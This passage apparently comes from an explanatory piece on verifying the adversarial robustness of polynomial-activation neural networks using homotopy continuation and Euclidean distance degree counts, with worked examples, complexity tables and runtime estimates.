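Suppose the margin is $g(z) = 4 - z_1^2 - 4z_2^2$, which two squaring neurons can compute. It is positive inside an ellipse. For the input $(1, 0)$ the equations are

$$(1 - 2\lambda)x_1 = 1, \qquad (1 - 8\lambda)x_2 = 0, \qquad x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 = 4.$$

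The second equation holds if $x_2 = 0$, which gives $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$ at distances 1 and 3. It also holds if $\lambda = 1/8$, which gives $(1.333, 0.745)$ and $(1.333, -0.745)$, both at distance 0.816. The input is therefore robust up to a radius of 0.816.

If we move the input to $(1.8, 0)$, then $\lambda = 1/8$ gives $x_1 = 2.4$ and $x_2^2 = -0.44$, so two of the four solutions become complex. The nearest real solution is now $(2, 0)$, at distance 0.2. The method must discard complex solutions before it compares distances, because the usual formula gives these two a squared distance of $-0.08$, which would make them look nearest.

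With more than two classes, a tie between the correct class and a rival changes the prediction only if no third class scores higher at that point. Writing this condition into the equations would add an unknown for every other class, but Alexandr and colleagues prove that the condition can be left out. Suppose $x$ is the nearest point to $\xi$ where the correct class ties with any rival, and a third class scores higher than the correct one at $x$. The correct class scores higher than the third class at $\xi$ and lower at $x$, so the two must tie somewhere on the line segment between them. That tie is closer to $\xi$, which contradicts the choice of $x$. The method can therefore solve one small system per rival and take the smallest distance. The argument requires only that the scores be continuous, so it also holds for ReLU networks.

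### Following solutions from an easy system

To solve the equations $F(z) = 0$, where $z$ stands for $x$ and $\lambda$ together, the researchers use homotopy continuation. This method starts from an easier system and follows its solutions while gradually changing it into the one of interest:

1. Choose a system $G(z) = 0$ with known solutions, at least as many as $F$ can have.
2. Form the mixture $H(z, t) = \gamma(1 - t)\,G(z) + t\,F(z)$, where $\gamma$ is a random complex number. At $t = 0$ it has the solutions of $G$, and at $t = 1$ those of $F$.
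3. Increase $t$ by a small step. For each solution, predict its new position from the tangent of its path, then correct the prediction with Newton's method. If the correction does not converge, try a smaller step.
4. At $t = 1$, drop the paths that have run off to infinity, keep the real solutions and take the one nearest to $\xi$.

The random number $\gamma$ keeps paths from colliding. Suppose we turn $x^2 - 1$ into $x^2 + 1$. With $\gamma = 1$, the solutions satisfy $x^2 = 1 - 2t$, so both reach 0 at $t = ½$, where Newton's method breaks down. With $\gamma = i$, the value of $x^2$ goes from 1 through $i$ to $-1$ and is never 0. A random $\gamma$ avoids such collisions with probability 1. However, every path then runs through the complex numbers, so we cannot restrict the method to real solutions from the start.

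The radius is exact only if the nearest point is among the solutions the solver finds. Homotopy continuation is guaranteed to find a solution only if it is isolated, and no solution is isolated if, for example, the input is the centre of a circular boundary.

The margin's gradient must also be non-zero at the nearest boundary point. Take the margin $z_2^2 - z_1^3$ and the input $(-1, 0)$. The nearest boundary point is the origin, at distance 1, where the boundary has a sharp point. The gradient is zero there, so the origin does not satisfy the first equation, and the system has no real solutions. The published algorithm starts with an infinite radius and lowers it whenever it finds a closer real solution, so it would certify this input at every radius. Slightly changing the constant in the output layer removes such points, and a verifier could also look for them by solving $g = 0$ and $\nabla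 g = 0$.

Rounding can also make the solver lose a path or jump to a neighbouring one. If the lost path leads to the nearest point, the reported radius is too large. *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic* (2020) presents a practical way to prove that a true solution lies close to a computed one. Such a proof does not rule out missing solutions, but if the number of distinct proven solutions equals a known upper bound, the list is complete.

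### The Euclidean distance degree

*The Euclidean Distance Degree of an Algebraic Variety* (Draisma, Horobeţ and colleagues, 2013) develops a theory of such counts. The Euclidean distance degree of a surface is the number of complex critical points of the squared distance from a generic point, excluding points where the surface is singular, such as the sharp point above. "Generic" means that the count is the same for all points outside an exceptional set of measure zero. The count is the same only if it includes non-real solutions. For example, the ellipse has degree 4, but all four critical points are real for $(1, 0)$ and only two are real for $(1.8, 0)$.

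For a generic polynomial of degree $D$ in $n$ variables, the Euclidean distance degree of the boundary is

$$D \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (D-1)^i.$$

Draisma and colleagues prove a more general bound for surfaces defined by several equations, which reduces to this formula when there is only one equation. The formula is an upper bound for every polynomial of degree $D$. It equals $2n$ for $D = 2$, $3(2^n - 1)$ for $D = 3$, and $2(3^n - 1)$ for $D = 4$.

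| Inputs | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 8 | 16 | 765 | 13,120 |
| 20 | 40 | 3,145,725 | about 7 billion |
| 784 | 1,568 | about $3 \times 10^{236}$ | about $2 \times 10^{374}$ |

The 1,568 critical points of a quadratic margin on MNIST are easy to find. For a fixed $\lambda$, the first equation is linear in $x$, so the roots of one polynomial in $\lambda$ give all the critical points. The search over a single number described in the section on worst-case complexity finds the right root without computing the others.

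Many surfaces have far fewer critical points than the bound. The cardioid, a heart-shaped curve of degree 4, has three, while the bound is 16. The bound itself is smaller for a network without constant terms, because its margin is zero along whole lines through the origin. The sum then stops at $n - 2$, which roughly halves the bound for a cubic. Special weights can reduce the number of critical points further. For $x_1^5 + x_2^5 + x_3^5 = 0$, this smaller bound is 25, but Draisma and colleagues compute 23 critical points. *The Euclidean Distance Degree of Fermat Hypersurfaces* (Lee, 2014) gives a formula for this family, with separate cases that depend on divisibility.

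### Why this count is not comparable with ReLU patterns

A generic cubic margin with 8 inputs has 765 critical points, and a ReLU network with 10 unstable neurons has at most 1,024 on/off patterns. These counts are similar, but the two problems are not equally hard because critical points and on/off patterns are different kinds of candidates.

Each ReLU activation pattern is a separate case, and branch and bound usually discards most cases in large groups. The homotopy method can't discard paths this way, because it must follow all of them to determine which one ends at the nearest point. The number of unstable neurons also falls as the perturbation radius shrinks, while the Euclidean distance degree does not depend on the radius.

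Alexandr and colleagues point out that each flat piece of a ReLU network's boundary has Euclidean distance degree 1, whereas a polynomial boundary has many critical points because it curves. A network with piecewise polynomial activations would have many pieces, each with many critical points.

The degree doesn't set a minimum amount of computation for other verifiers either. VPN verified most MNIST images for a network of degree 4 without looking for critical points.

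### How the architecture changes the count

For a network with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons and activation $t^d$, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the degree for generic weights is

$$d \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} (d-1)^i, \qquad m = \min(n, h).$$

If there are fewer neurons than inputs, the margin depends on only $h$ weighted sums of the inputs, where $h$ is the number of neurons. We can rotate the coordinates so that the margin depends on only the first $h$ of them, and the nearest point then matches the input in all the others. With 16 cubing neurons, the count is therefore 196,605 for any image with at least 16 pixels. By the researchers' formula, the count stops growing once $h$ reaches the number of inputs, $n$, although they write that the difficulty grows exponentially with the width even when $n$ is fixed.

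The same idea applies to VPN's degree-2 networks with 16 neurons. Their margins depend on 32 weighted sums, so there are at most 64 critical points, even on STL10 images with 27,648 inputs.

With $s$ hidden layers, the margin has degree $D = d^s$. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, the count reaches the full bound for that degree. If the first layer is that wide and all later ones have a single neuron, the count falls to

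$$D \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (d-1)^i.$$

There are fewer critical points when the later layers receive only one number, the value $P(x)$ of a polynomial of degree $d$. The boundary then consists of $d^{s-1}$ separate surfaces on which $P$ is constant, and each has as many critical points as the boundary of a degree-$d$ polynomial. For two inputs and three squaring layers of widths 2, 1 and 1, this gives 16 critical points instead of 64. Such a network is also much less expressive, since its answer depends on the input only through $P(x)$.

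No formula covers the cases in between, so the researchers computed some of them numerically. The last column follows from the generic formula.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Activation | Computed degree | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | $t^2$ | 36 | 52 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | $t^2$ | 64 | 160 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | $t^2$ | 128 | 160 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | $t^2$ | 260 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | $t^2$ | 168 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | $t^2$ | 328 | 456 |
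| 3 | 3, 2 | $t^3$ | 333 | 657 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | $t^3$ | 81 | 657 |

In the last two rows, swapping the widths changes the count by a factor of four. A first layer with two neurons reduces the problem to two variables, and the count of 81 equals the bound for degree 9 in two variables. A narrow second layer helps less because the first layer has already mixed all three inputs.

Alexandr and colleagues also studied lightning self-attention, which omits the usual softmax step. For a matrix $X$ with one column per token, the layer computes $VX(X^\top A X)$, where $V$ and $A$ are learned matrices. Every output is cubic in the entries of $X$, and so is the margin after a linear output layer. The table gives the largest count they found for each number of inputs.

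| Inputs | Generic cubic | Largest attention count |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 39 |
| 6 | 189 | 143 |
| 8 | 765 | 479 |
| 9 | 1,533 | 895 |
| 10 | 3,069 | 1,155 |

Restricting the matrices lowers the count much further. When there is a single token, $V$ has one row, and $A$ has rank 1, the margin is a product of three weighted sums plus a constant, and the count stays at 12 however long the token's vector is.

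These counts are, strictly speaking, lower bounds on the true degrees, because the search could have stopped too early, though they are probably accurate. Following all the paths of a generic cubic did not work well, because most of them diverged and the solver lost valid solutions. The researchers instead picked a point and weights at random, then chose the output constant and the input so that the point was critical. They moved the weights and the input around closed loops, which can carry one critical point to another, until new loops stopped producing new solutions.

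Once a solver has all the critical points for one network, it can solve for another input or another network of the same design by tracking only those points. The researchers did this for 15,000 inputs per plot on a small attention layer with 17 critical points.

### Weights for which the count drops

Some weights give fewer critical points than the architecture's generic count. For one layer of squaring neurons, Alexandr and colleagues describe all the exceptions. Let the margin be $x^\top A x + b^\top x + c$, and let $r$ be the number of distinct non-zero eigenvalues of $A$. The number of critical points is usually $2r$. It is $2r + 1$ if the margin is linear but not constant along some direction, as when the boundary is a parabola, and $2r - 2$ if the boundary has a singular point, as when it is two crossing lines.

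In the plane, ellipses and hyperbolas therefore have degree 4, parabolas 3, and circles and pairs of crossing lines 2. With many inputs, repeated eigenvalues can greatly reduce the number of critical points. In 784 dimensions, a sphere has 2 critical points, while an ellipsoid whose axes all have different lengths has 1,568.

The researchers suggest training networks towards such exceptions. They added a penalty to the loss of a small quadratic network to push its boundary towards two crossing lines, and report that this reduced the degree from 4 to 2. However, a penalty normally brings a quantity close to zero, but not exactly to zero. For example, the boundary $x_1 x_2 = 0$ has degree 2, but $x_1 x_2 = 0.001$ still has degree 4. To get the lower degree, one would have to round the trained weights to the exact exception and check that the network still works.

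### How many of the solutions are real?

Only real critical points can be the nearest point, and there are often far fewer of them. Alexandr and colleagues estimate their number for networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer and random weights. With one input, the expected number is

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{2d-1}},$$

compared with $d$ complex ones. For $d = 50$ that is about 5 out of 50. With $n$ inputs, they prove that the expected number grows at most like $d^{n/2}$, while the complex count grows like $d^n$.

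This result holds for a fixed number of inputs as the degree grows, while image classifiers have many inputs and a low degree. The bound contains an unspecified factor that depends on $n$, so we can't use it to estimate how many real critical points to expect for a cubic network on MNIST. Trained weights may also behave differently from random ones. Even if there were few real critical points, homotopy continuation would be no faster, because it still has to follow the complex paths.

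### The largest problems solved

The timed experiments used networks with 8 inputs, two classes and hidden layers of 6 or 10 neurons. For 80 of the 160 test inputs, the researchers had planted a counterexample during training, at a distance of at least 98% of the perturbation radius. The method correctly reported all 80 as not robust. It also found 20% to 60% of the other inputs not robust, depending on the network and radius.

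| Activation | Neurons | Critical points | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t^2$ | 6 | 12 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| $t^2$ | 10 | 16 | 0.03 |
| $t^3$ | 6 | 189 | 5.4 to 5.8 |
| $t^3$ | 10 | 765 | 4.5 to 4.6 |

The numbers of critical points in this table come from the formula for one hidden layer, the only depth consistent with such short times. The narrower cubic network took slightly longer, although it has only a quarter as many critical points. A likely reason is that the solver chooses its starting system from the list of terms in the polynomial, which is the same for both widths. The solver therefore probably follows as many paths for the narrow network, most of which diverge to infinity. Having fewer critical points saves time only if the solver uses the structure that reduces their number.

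At about 170 solutions a second, the speed for the wider cubic network, a generic cubic with 20 inputs would take about five hours per rival class, and one with 30 inputs would take more than 200 days. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that each path takes no longer to follow with more inputs. The paper gives no run times for the attention layers, which had up to 10 inputs.

Image verifiers also usually need a slightly different distance. The nearest boundary point may have pixel values below 0 or above 1, so the true radius for valid images could be larger. Most of the earlier results are also for boxes instead of balls. The smallest box that reaches the boundary may touch it at a corner, along an edge or on a larger face, and each corner, edge and larger face has its own system of equations. Even if one system covers each opposite pair, 8 inputs require 3,280 systems.
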